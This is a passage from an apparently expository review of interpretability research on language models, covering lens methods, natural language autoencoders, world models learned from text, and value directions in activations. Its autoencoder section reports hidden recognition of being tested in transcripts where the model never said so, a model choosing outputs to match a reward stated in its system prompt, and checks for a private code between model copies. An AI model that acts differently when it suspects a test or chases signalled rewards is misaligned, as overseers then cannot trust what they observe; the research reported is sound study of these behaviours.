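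The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, write in their commentary that the J-space may only approximate the representations the model uses for flexible reasoning. A vocabulary can have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" where the model needs only one concept. The model might also distinguish a dog that does something from a dog that something happens to, although no token marks that difference.

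Even where a J-lens vector does match a concept, a vector with a word as its label is not itself a word. Several experiments show these vectors acting more like concepts:

- Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet normally answers 大 ("big"). Swapping the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long").
- Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 192 such tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, the standard swap worked 76 times and a doubled one 101 times.
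- Given a passage that implied France, the model could be told either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector in early workspace layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it.

In the last case, the model was using a vector for "France" to avoid saying "France", and an impulse to say the word wouldn't help it do that.

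The second experiment worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A list of words from the lens may also stand for something that has no exact word. When Sonnet had read only "shark" in a list, the lens produced "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that the 25 or so active vectors could be facets of a single object or scene. Later tests support this, since only one or two words from a list of unrelated words appeared in the lens at any one layer. The lens also doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another, or whether the model has something like a grammar for its thoughts. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could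 belong to a statement, a question or a false belief about spiders.

Dehaene and Naccache also give a reason to distinguish what a system can report from what it holds in words. They helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, the source of the comparison in the paper's title. According to this theory, the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once, and people can report this information because it reaches the processes that produce speech. A person can therefore report seeing a red square, even though the visual image doesn't have to be made of words. Concepts in the J-space could also be reportable without being made of words.

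Nanda's explanation of why the lens works fits this reading. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves information about basketball before it is clear whether the text will mention the sport. Many later computations could use that information, so it helps if they all read it from the same direction. One of those computations outputs the word "basketball", so a method that looks for whatever makes the model output that word will find a direction close to the shared one. On this account, the vocabulary is a convenient way to find concepts that need not themselves be verbal.

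Nanda's group also tried to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen. The multilingual and misspelling tests worked, and swapping named items had a weak effect in the expected direction. The rhyme planning and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the unspoken concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, since a model might get to "Paris" by combining "capital city" with general Frenchness, without first identifying France. So the evidence for a shared store of concepts is fairly strong, but it is less clear that every detail of the Claude results applies to other models.

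### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder removes the restriction to single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector. Training tries to minimise the average of

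‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output.

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to recover activations from those descriptions more accurately. The main objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, although a penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its starting point.

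The standard score for the reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. These scores are high for a few paragraphs of text, but they are based on squared distances, which can make the results seem more accurate than they are. At 0.75, the typical error is still half as large as the error from guessing the mean.

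The descriptions can reveal information that the model doesn't write down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt's only obvious cue, a reference to vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

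They also used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description that referred to being in an evaluation. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two ordinary coding sessions (4%) also had such a description, and both were about designing evaluations.

To test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses, the researchers edited them. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, then steered the model with the difference. This changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time.

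In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. This result is more convincing because the edit didn't mention the output it was meant to produce.

However, the descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, though this effect was too noisy to check any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same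 throughout training even as the reconstruction improved, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee an accurate description.

### What a translation can show

Words can describe things that aren't made of words, so being able to turn an activation into English and back with most of its variance intact doesn't show that the activation was linguistic. For example, Llama 2 represents a city's position as two quantities. A description could give the latitude and longitude, and a reconstructor could recover the position from them, but this wouldn't make the original representation verbal.

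The design of the reconstructor further weakens the inference. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. If the verbaliser could write out the entire input text, the reconstructor could process it through the same layers and recover the activation almost perfectly, whatever format the activation is in. The descriptions are too short for that, but some quote sentences from the input, so the score partly reflects how well a description can stand in for the original text.

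Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also considered whether the two copies had developed a private code that hid information in the choice or order of words. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text. This is good evidence that the recovered content isn't tied to a particular wording, but it doesn't show whether the model held that content in words, because a mental picture can also be described in both English and French.

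The method also cannot show that an activation holds non-verbal content. The verbaliser always produces text, just as the logit lens always produces tokens, so it would produce prose even for a wholly non-verbal activation. The variance that the reconstruction misses could be non-verbal content, but it could also be verbal content that the verbaliser left out, or noise.

A stricter test would limit how much the decoder can do, and the "oracle lens" that Gurnee and colleagues built comes closer to this. It proposes a list of short phrases and converts each into a direction that indicates the model is about to say it. A weighted sum of those directions then has to match the activation. For example, the phrases for buggy code included "delete keys while iterating", which correctly identified the bug. In Haiku 4.5, the sums captured 31% of the variance on average.

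The 31% figure is not directly comparable with the 60% to 80% for natural language autoencoders, because the researchers first rescaled the activations to even out the variance across directions. But it is a better guide to the format of the internal state, because a reconstructor can use all it has learned about language to turn a description into a vector, while a sum can only add directions already tied to phrases. A better search for phrases might raise the figure, and some of the 31% may reflect concepts that merely lie close to the phrases the model would use for them.

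## What do models trained on text represent about the world outside text?

Most text depends on things outside it. Taxi directions depend on a street plan, and a list of chess moves depends on where the pieces stand. A model could predict such text by representing the streets or the pieces, which researchers call having a world model. Or it could represent neither and rely on shortcuts, which are patterns in the text that usually give the right next token.

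### A board reconstructed from moves

Board games are a good place to start because researchers know exactly what the "world" is. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc captures any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses, and the captured discs change colour. A move is legal only if it captures something, so legality depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves doesn't include.

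In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and nobody gave it the rules or told it that a board exists. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

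A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, could then read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes, however, never had an error rate below 20%.

Li and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board, adjusting its activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors against 2.59). Memorised sequences can't easily explain this, because no legal sequence leads to those boards.

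The linear probes had failed because they looked for each disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so no single direction corresponds to black. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for colour probes. Adding a "mine" vector at each layer flipped a disc in the model's representation as effectively as the more elaborate edits had. The board state is therefore both readable and used, by the definitions applied to facts.

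The model also has other ways of finding a legal move. From about halfway through the game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors per position, so the model seems to use both methods at once. Beckmann and Queloz expect language models in general to mix mechanisms like this. They suggest asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task, rather than whether the model as a whole understands.

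Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 3% and 6% for those trained on random games and to between 22% and 37% for those trained on real tournament games.

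### Places and dates

Ordinary text gives only scattered hints about geography, unlike Othello moves, which determine the board completely. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to recover the coordinates of places from Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used three sets of place names, covering the world, the United States and New York City. They also trained probes to predict a date for names associated with a particular time.

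A probe could predict where places are fairly well even if the model contained no map. If the activations only encoded "French", the probe could learn where France is and put every French town in the middle of it. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole blocks of places, such as a country, out of the probe's training and tested it on them. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the result as showing that the features are directional, which means that the probe's directions carry some information about where a place lies even in regions it was not trained on.

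*More than Correlation* (2023) found similar maps in two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Probes trained on the distances between cities also worked on cities that were not in their training data. This suggests that the activations reflect the layout of the world and not just a memorised pair of coordinates for each city.

Text can teach a model roughly where towns are because people mention nearby towns together more often than distant ones. Counts of joint mentions therefore give a rough table of distances, from which one can draw a map. One could fairly call this map a summary of the text, but it is also a map of the towns, and it is more useful to ask whether the model can do anything else with it.

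### Colour, taste and movement

Perception is a harder case, because much of what people know about how things look or feel never gets written down. Text still carries a surprising amount of information about how things look or feel. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abdou and others in which BERT's activations for colours had a geometry related to a standard three-dimensional colour space.

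In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities* (2024), Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours, pitches, tastes and other sensations are. The ratings correlated with people's, and those for colour reproduced the colour wheel. But the prompts gave the colours as hex codes, which state how much red, green and blue is in each. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the spectrum but next to each other on the wheel, and a model could work this out from the codes because both colours contain a lot of red. The models may have been comparing the numbers in the codes, which takes some knowledge of colour but less than the result first suggests.

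In *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Agreement was good for qualities that don't involve the senses, such as how emotional a word is. It was lower for sensory qualities and lowest for motor ones, such as how much an activity involves the hands. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

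Studying people who were born blind can show how much people learn about appearance from testimony. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind, along with sighted people, to sort animals by shape, skin texture, size and colour. The two groups largely agreed, except about colour. If blind people learned from descriptions, colour should have been easy for them, because sighted people found it the easiest property to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that bats are mammals can make a good guess about their texture, but can't work out in the same way whether they are brown or grey.

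A language model's training text contains "elephants are grey" far more times than anyone hears it, so the model may do better on colour facts than a person who relies on inference. But people born blind can touch a cat and climb stairs. Although their knowledge of appearance therefore shows that much visual knowledge doesn't require vision, it doesn't show that text alone is enough. Models did worst on the motor ratings in Xu's study, which concern the kind of experience that blind people have and text models lack.

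### What text teaches about seeing

Another way to test what a text model knows about vision is to give it images and see how quickly it learns to use them. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes on text. They then attached a vision encoder, a network that turns images into vectors, and trained the combined system on about a million captioned images and a further 3.5 million examples, about 2 million of which included images. Models first trained on more text generally gave better answers about images.

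The kind of text mattered too. The researchers trained sixteen 3-billion-parameter models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. On tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations, the best models had been trained either on text that involves a lot of reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or on text that describes how things look, such as writing on art and food. The benefit of visual descriptions levelled off quickly, while that of reasoning-heavy text kept growing. Perception depended more on the vision encoder and the image training.

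So text seems to prepare a model to reason about what is in a picture more than to see it. Every model in these experiments eventually trained on images, so the results show how much text helps a model learn visual tasks, not what a text-only model can already do. On that question, Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which text-only models wrote programs that draw scenes. A vision model trained on those drawings then worked on real photographs.

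### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If text and images both carry information about the same world, models trained on either might develop similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models grow and train on more varied data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares text and images to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners see of real objects.

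Two models' activations can't be compared entry by entry, because their entries have no common meaning and the vectors may have different lengths. The usual measure compares neighbours instead. Researchers take a set of images with captions, give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and list the k nearest neighbours of each item within its own model. The score for n pairs is

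(1/n) × the sum over all pairs i of |T(i) ∩ V(i)| / k,

where T(i) is the set of neighbours of caption i and V(i) the set of neighbours of image i. Han and colleagues use k = 20. Suppose the 20 images nearest to a photograph of a beagle and the 20 captions nearest to its caption have five pairs in common. The score for the beagle is 5/20 = 0.25. With 1,000 pairs, random neighbours would give about 0.02.

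The scores in the original study rose with the quality of the language model but reached only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models. Some of the gap surely reflects a real difference, since a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph.

The measure detects whether two models represent the same things as similar, so even a perfect score would establish less than the name implies. If a language model's colour wheel were rotated by a third, with red where green should be, every colour would keep its neighbours and the score for colours would not change. We would expect a model to learn such similarities from text, but a match between models would still leave open how well the language model's colours correspond to the colours of actual objects.

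Othello offers a more controlled test of convergence. Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. They report up to 99% accuracy, even without examples of matching positions, and high similarity between the models' board features. The models agree strongly despite their different designs and sizes, but they all learned from the same kind of data about one small, fully determined world. This is the easiest case for the hypothesis, so it is weak evidence about whether a text model and an image model should represent beagles similarly.

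### Good predictions from a bad map

The main objection to the claim that language models have world models is that a system can predict well without one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A high rate of legal moves is therefore weak evidence of a world model on its own.

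They then trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The training routes were shortest paths between pickups and drop-offs in real taxi records, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, or random walks. All of the models did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. The model trained on shortest paths found the exact shortest path for 97% of new trips.

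Vafa and colleagues added a test called compression. If two routes to the same destination pass through the same intersection, the model should allow the same continuations from there. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. When they reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the same rate as the model's, looked much more like Manhattan.

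Detours showed why this matters. The researchers occasionally replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and checked whether it still reached the destination by a valid route:

| Share of turns replaced | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A driver with even a poor map could cope with one wrong turn in a hundred. The shortest-path model apparently learned what good routes look like from the starting point, and could not find its way after leaving one. Random walks take unusual routes through out-of-the-way parts of the city, so a rule that works only for sensible trips would fail too often during training for the model to learn it.

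The same pattern appeared in Othello. The model trained on random games did well on the new tests and played on correctly after forced moves, while one trained on tournament games failed. This qualifies the original Othello result, whose best numbers come from random games. It is also a bit worrying for language models, because human writing is more like tournament play in that people write about what interests them and leave out what they find boring.

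### Ellipses or forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets at regular intervals in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

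The model predicted forces poorly, although this should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas fitted its predictions with nonsensical terms such as the cosine of the cosine of one of the masses, and the formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

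The researchers ran a smaller test on three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the force at 10 of 450 points on an orbit and asked for the rest. The results were mostly poor, although these models have certainly read Newton's law. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned forces, so the models also had to guess which law to apply. The test shows that knowing a law is different from recognising where it applies, but it covered only five solar systems and older models, so it doesn't show much more.

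*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure to particular design choices. Vafa's model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those of any two tokens. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate position, a model can't compute the planet's distance from the sun.

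Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise to make it robust to its own errors, and varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape less well. The network with 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, while the one with two seems to compute the pull of gravity, as Newton did.

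The physics explains why two positions force the issue. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt².

The first two terms give the planet's next position if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The last term adds the bend caused by the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions can't predict the next by continuing an ellipse, so it has to compute the bend. But this also makes the probe result less impressive. You can calculate the acceleration by subtraction from the two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, so a network that predicts well already has much of what a probe needs to recover the force.

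The network that fits ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, and an ellipse is a correct description of an orbit. This network does have a world model, which is good for continuing orbits but bad for answering new questions about forces. The two networks had the same basic design and were trained on the same orbits, but they learned to represent different things because one had a longer context. This counts against a strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis.

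### The structure of text

Some critics think that language models are in this position with respect to almost everything. Benjamin Spiegel argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that Othello is misleading because it is already a game of symbols. The moves determine the board, and two people can play the whole game with pen and paper, which is not true of a physical task like sweeping a floor. There is also no reason to think that a description of a room determines everything about the room. Training rewards a model only for information that helps to predict the next token, so if something easier than a world model is enough for that, the model will probably learn it instead.

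Spiegel also describes how a model could imitate knowledge of the world. The sentence "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical but absurd, because fridges are bigger than apples. A system that had never encountered either could still reject the sentence if its grammar had a category for each noun and a rule for which nouns can be inside which others. With enough text it could learn all these rules, but in Spiegel's view it still would not know what the sentence means.

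A model could in principle learn a separate rule for each pair of nouns, but 10,000 nouns make about 50 million pairs. Giving each noun a rough size takes only 10,000 numbers and also covers pairs that never occur in the text. A model has limited storage and many other facts to keep, so the sizes are often easier to learn. For the same reason, coordinates are likely to be easier to learn than a table of distances between cities. The easiest thing to learn is therefore sometimes a representation of the world, though the taxi models show that training doesn't always find the compact solution.

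The part of the objection about missing information is stronger. Compression can't recover information that the text doesn't contain, and we would expect the poor match on motor ratings if text contains little about how movements feel. A model could represent that a fridge is bigger than an apple but represent only vaguely how to carry a fridge upstairs.

### Telling a world model from shortcuts

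The taxi models passed both of the usual tests, legal predictions and a successful probe, so passing them doesn't settle what a model represents. The random-label test that Vafa and colleagues ran on Othello can make the opposite error and fail a model that has learned about the board. They assigned each board a 0 or 1 at random, trained the model further on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different move orders that led to the same board. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. But when the models had to learn to say which player has more discs, training on Othello raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. A likely reason is that the activations contain the order of the moves as well as the board, and further training on random labels can use either, so the test penalises a model for remembering more than the board.

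Editing the supposed world model and checking how the output changes is more informative, especially in situations the training data doesn't cover. Li's impossible boards are the best example so far. A shortcut that depends on the order of the moves should fail there, because the list of moves contradicts the edited board. But Li scored those edits only on the next move. A harder test would continue the game for ten moves and check whether the edited board leads to the same play whatever moves came before it. A similar test for the taxi models would edit the model's internal representation to close one street, then check whether routes from every direction avoid it.

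Researchers could test whether a language model uses its coordinates as a map by shifting its representation of Lisbon along the longitude direction until the probe places the city in eastern Europe. They could then ask the model for Lisbon's time zone, the length of a flight from Warsaw and the nearest sea. The model would be using a map if all its answers changed to fit the new location, whereas a change in only the stated longitude would mean that it stores the coordinates as a separate fact about Lisbon. The J-space experiment that swapped France for China was a small test of this kind and had mixed results.

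The result could also depend on when in training someone tests the model. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network apparently memorises its training data for a long time, then suddenly starts to get new cases right, usually while its internal complexity falls. Such a network would look like a collection of shortcuts at first and a compact rule later. A large language model learns millions of things at once, some common and some very rare, so it probably has compact representations of some parts of the world and a patchwork of shortcuts for others.

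## Where are values represented inside a model?

Researchers look for values in a model much as they look for places or languages, by searching for directions in its activations that represent them. They have found directions for benevolence, fairness, fear and many similar concepts, and shifting the activations along these directions changes what the model writes. It is harder to tell whether the model holds these values, because it needs a concept of kindness to write cruel characters as well as kind ones.

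### Extracting a value vector

To extract a vector for benevolence, researchers sort a model's replies to many questions into those that express benevolence and those that don't. They average the activations over the tokens of each reply. The value vector is the average for the benevolent replies minus the average for the others, as with other steering vectors.

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. Averaged over each reply's tokens, the activations are (4, 2) and (6, 4) for two benevolent replies, and (1, 3) and (3, 1) for two other replies. The group averages are (5, 3) and (2, 2), so the benevolence vector is their difference, (3, 1). To steer the model at half strength, a researcher would add (1.5, 0.5) to its activations at every token.

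Averaging cancels out random variation within each group, but the vector still includes everything that differs between the groups. If the benevolent replies were also longer and more cheerful, the vector (3, 1) would partly represent length and cheerfulness.

### Unprompted values and values on instruction

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the values a model shows unprompted with those it shows on instruction. They used the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which include benevolence, achievement, security and power. The models answered 26,334 real questions to chatbots, either with no system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) or with one that assigned them a value. The researchers used another model to sort the replies, then derived an "intrinsic" and a "prompted" vector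 for each value.

The two vectors for a value pointed partly the same way in every layer. To isolate what is peculiar to the intrinsic vector, the researchers subtracted its projection onto the prompted one:

v_int − (v_int · v_prompt / v_prompt · v_prompt) v_prompt

If the intrinsic vector is (3, 1), as above, and the prompted one is (4, 3), the fraction is 15/25 = 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (4, 3) from the intrinsic vector leaves (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to the prompted vector.

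They then steered Qwen 2.5 7B with each vector and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages, although the vectors came from English text. These are the average changes over the ten values:

| Vector added | Multiple-choice answers (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the shared part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
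| Prompted, without the shared part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The shared part therefore produces most of the intrinsic vector's effect, and that effect isn't tied to the language of the examples. The prompted vector has an extra component that helps a lot with multiple-choice answers. Part of this component seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors was similar for all ten values, and steering along the average difference also made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations more closely. The prompted-only part also favours a few obvious keywords, such as "achieve" and "excellence", which may help more with a questionnaire that spells out each value than with an open-ended answer.

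The shared directions also reproduced the layout of Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with similar ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. At the level of its four broad groups of values, the match had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. However, a model could learn from text that ambition often conflicts with benevolence without being ambitious or benevolent.

### Value neurons

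Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, so researchers can identify the neurons that add to it in the direction of a value vector. Han and colleagues kept the 15% of neurons whose vectors had the largest projections onto the plane of the intrinsic and prompted vectors. They counted a neuron as shared if its vector pointed within 30 degrees of the direction common to both. Amplifying the shared neurons often increased a value's expression more than amplifying those specific to either vector.

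*Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a far smaller number. Its method, ValueLocate, instructs a model to adopt a value or its opposite and then answer questions about everyday situations. A neuron counts as a value neuron if the share of prompts on which it fires differs by at least three percentage points between the two conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found that fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in each layer met this threshold, or at most 57 per layer, and most of them were around layer 15 of 32.

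Changing the activations of 10 to 50 of these neurons made the model's answers express the value more strongly, as scored by another language model. Changing the same number of random neurons had little effect. So the selected neurons do affect the answers, but the percentage mostly reflects the cut-off, and neither 0.4% nor 15% measures how many neurons a value needs. The researchers chose a cut-off of three points because the text stayed fluent there and the value scores stayed fairly high. A lower cut-off would have included more neurons.

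ValueLocate also relies entirely on instructions, so some of the neurons it finds may respond to being told to play a part. A third method, in *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025), looks for neurons that fire for one value and not for others. It scores each neuron by how evenly its firing is spread over 12 values, from 0 for a neuron that fires for only one value to about 2.5 for one that fires equally for all 12. This method misses neurons that several values share, although Han's results suggest that neurons shared between two ways of expressing a value are often the most effective.

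### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these foundations in seven base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and in their post-trained versions. They made a vector for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios, then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

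Every base model separated the posts along all five vectors, so next-token prediction is enough to produce these directions. The separation could be slight, though. Given one post that fits the foundation and one that doesn't, the weakest vectors may rank them correctly as little as 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Post-training affected the directions differently across model families. It made the care foundation stand out more in Llama 3.1 8B and made all five foundations stand out less in Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering a model by adding a foundation's vector shifted answers to a moral questionnaire in nearly every model, but post-training made Llama 3.1 8B about three and a half times as responsive to steering and the Qwen models two to four times less responsive.

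The location also varied between models. The sparse-autoencoder features that best matched the moral vectors were in layers 15 to 19 of the Llama models, but in the early and late layers of the post-trained Qwen 2.5 7B. Some features covered only part of a moral foundation. For care, one group responded to physical suffering and another to emotional distress. Steering with the ten best features worked at least as well as steering with the whole vector in 17 of 20 tests.

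Yu and colleagues take their results as evidence that models have an organised moral framework rather than only mimicking moral language. But a model that only mimicked moral language well would also need to distinguish care from cruelty.

### Which kind of good?

People can call a deed, a sentence or a watch good, but they rarely confuse moral, grammatical and economic value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse them in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, the sentences were grammatically correct but mentioned a cheap or expensive object in the background. Morality was therefore unrelated to grammar in the first set and to price in the second. People's ratings of morality and grammar were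 almost uncorrelated (0.05).

Many models mixed them up. Qwen 2.5 7B gave 9.29 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10, to a correct sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water. It gave −3.77 to an equally correct one about abandoning children at a rest stop. The correlations below show what the models' ratings followed:

| Model | Grammar ratings: with morality | Grammar ratings: with grammar | Economic ratings: with morality | Economic ratings: with price |
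|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

In the two commercial models, morality affected economic ratings but not grammar ratings. The economic result is less certain because the ratings were compared with shop prices, and nobody checked whether people would make the same mistake. In every model, moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price.

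The activations showed the same overlap in both base and post-trained models. Reversing the moral component of Qwen 2.5 7B's activations raised the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and also improved its grammar ratings, so moral content was interfering with the other judgements. The vectors did not respond to unrelated scales such as the size of animals, which suggests that the mixing is specific to kinds of value.

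A direction that separates good examples from bad ones can therefore measure a different kind of goodness from the one it is named for. If a developer used a "good writing" direction to grade essays, a well-written essay about a massacre might get a lower grade because of its subject. The relationship between two kinds of goodness can also change between layers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, sentences' scores on the moral and economic vectors were positively correlated in early layers (0.37) but strongly negatively correlated in layer 17 (−0.80). Checking a direction at one layer therefore doesn't establish what it measures at another.

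The word "value" can cause a similar confusion, because in reinforcement learning the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for value in this sense in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets only +1 or −1 as feedback. For paragraphs written after the player has worked out the rule, they subtracted the activations before the paragraph satisfies the rule from the activations after.

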